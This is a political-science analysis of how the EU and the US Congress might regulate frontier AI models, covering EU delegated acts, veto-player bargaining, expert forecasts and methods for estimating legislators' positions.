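### What can the EU change without a new law?

The EU's duties for general-purpose models already apply, so the Commission can investigate and fine developers, and publish guidelines on how it interprets the duties, without new legislation from the Parliament and the Council. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups urges the EU to follow up with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

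The Commission can update the computing threshold for systemic-risk models through a delegated act, which takes effect unless a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments objects. Opponents of a change must therefore gather enough votes to block it, whereas under the ordinary procedure its supporters must gather enough to pass it.

In the earlier example, seven governments have ideal points at 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a qualified majority is five. If the present rule is at 4, a stricter law would fail because the government at 4 is the pivot and already has what it wants. A delegated act at 8 could survive because five governments must object to block it. Only those at 1, 3, 4 and 5 would prefer the old rule, and the one at 6 would be indifferent. The Commission could therefore move the rule from 4 to 8 if the Parliament did not object.

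The Commission could use this power to expand or reduce the set of models that count as posing systemic risk, but not to require a licence before training. A licence requirement would take a new law, and proposing one would give governments a chance to weaken duties that they already dislike. A Commission that wants stricter rules therefore has a reason to try enforcement and delegated acts first.

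Recent statements fit this. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models and for closer safety cooperation with Canada and the UK (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). After the American elections, she said work with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing such rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. In Uuk's summary, neither remark promised a new EU law.

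The European Council, where national leaders meet, will return to AI on 5 February 2027. It can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot make one. The Brussels Times reports that the leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton during their first long discussion of AI, in Dublin. Von der Leyen's public account of the discussion emphasised investment and industrial use.

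If the February meeting led to an immediate proposal, the law would take effect in October 2027 at the speed of the Digital Omnibus, or in May 2030 at the speed of the original Act. New duties would probably take longer than the Omnibus because no deadline would force a decision. The prediction is therefore that the Commission will use its existing powers during 2027 and that no new duties for frontier developers will apply before 2028. It would count against this prediction if a new law were in force by December 2027, or if the Commission asked questions during 2027 but took no further action.

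A serious incident in Europe could lead to new duties sooner if a suitable bill were already under negotiation, as the Omnibus was when negotiators added the ban on nudifiers. Divisions in the Parliament would make a new law harder to pass and a delegated act harder to stop.

### What do people in the field expect?

Most published forecasts also predict that Congress will pass little comprehensive legislation. At a panel in December 2026, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect a president to sign one in that time, and Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive (Keith). WilmerHale also thinks broad preemption is unlikely.

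Safety advocates are somewhat more hopeful. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella that he was optimistic about bipartisan work, and named bills on incident reporting and on "kill switches", which would let people shut down dangerous systems. He was also trying to encourage Congress to act, so his remarks are partly advocacy. Law firms also have an interest, since they sell advice on preparing for new rules.

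These forecasts agree with the models, but that is only weak confirmation because both rely on the same vote counts. The National Law Review cites the veto and the filibuster, and treats a major incident as the main exception, much as the example does. But it does not suggest that a court defeat for the states could make a strict federal law easier to pass. A court ruling would therefore test the bargaining model better than another year without legislation would.

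### Measuring positions before the votes

The legislators' ideal points are the least certain inputs. Legislators have cast few votes on frontier AI, and their positions on the left–right scale may be a poor guide to their views on it. For example, Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed a compulsory shutdown mechanism, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley joined a Democrat in proposing liability for hacking by AI agents. The Senate's 73–25 vote in November to advance a bill on federal permits and data centres shows that large coalitions are possible, but it is weak evidence of how the same senators would vote on safety audits.

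Researchers could ask congressional staff and outside experts, separately, for the strictest law that each senator would prefer to today's state laws. Calculating this limit from a senator's ideal point doubles any error in the ideal point, and asking directly would avoid that. Researchers could ask the question once about a federal law that sets a ceiling on state rules and once about a law that sets a floor. The difference between the two answers would help show how much additional strictness a senator would accept in return for preemption.

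Earlier bills can help too. Scott Wiener will enter the House in January, and his two California bills show what he proposed and what he later accepted. Co-sponsorship and membership of the new House caucus on AI safety are weaker evidence because they require little commitment. The president's written veto threats against particular bills would be more informative than his interviews, although he may bluff in the threats too.

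Researchers should publish the answers before negotiators publish a text, together with an estimate of the rules that each side expects if talks fail. Otherwise, they could adjust the ideal points afterwards to fit the outcome. They should also publish probabilities. Because most bills fail, a simple prediction of no federal law in 2027 will probably be right whether or not the model is any good.

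Votes on amendments would test more of the model. If Republicans who had seemed reluctant supported a stricter audit rule while more willing ones opposed it, a single scale of strictness would describe their views poorly. Researchers could then try separate scales for safety duties and preemption. Before the February summit, they could also list the EU governments they expect to object to a lower computing threshold, then compare the list with what those governments do if the Commission proposes one.
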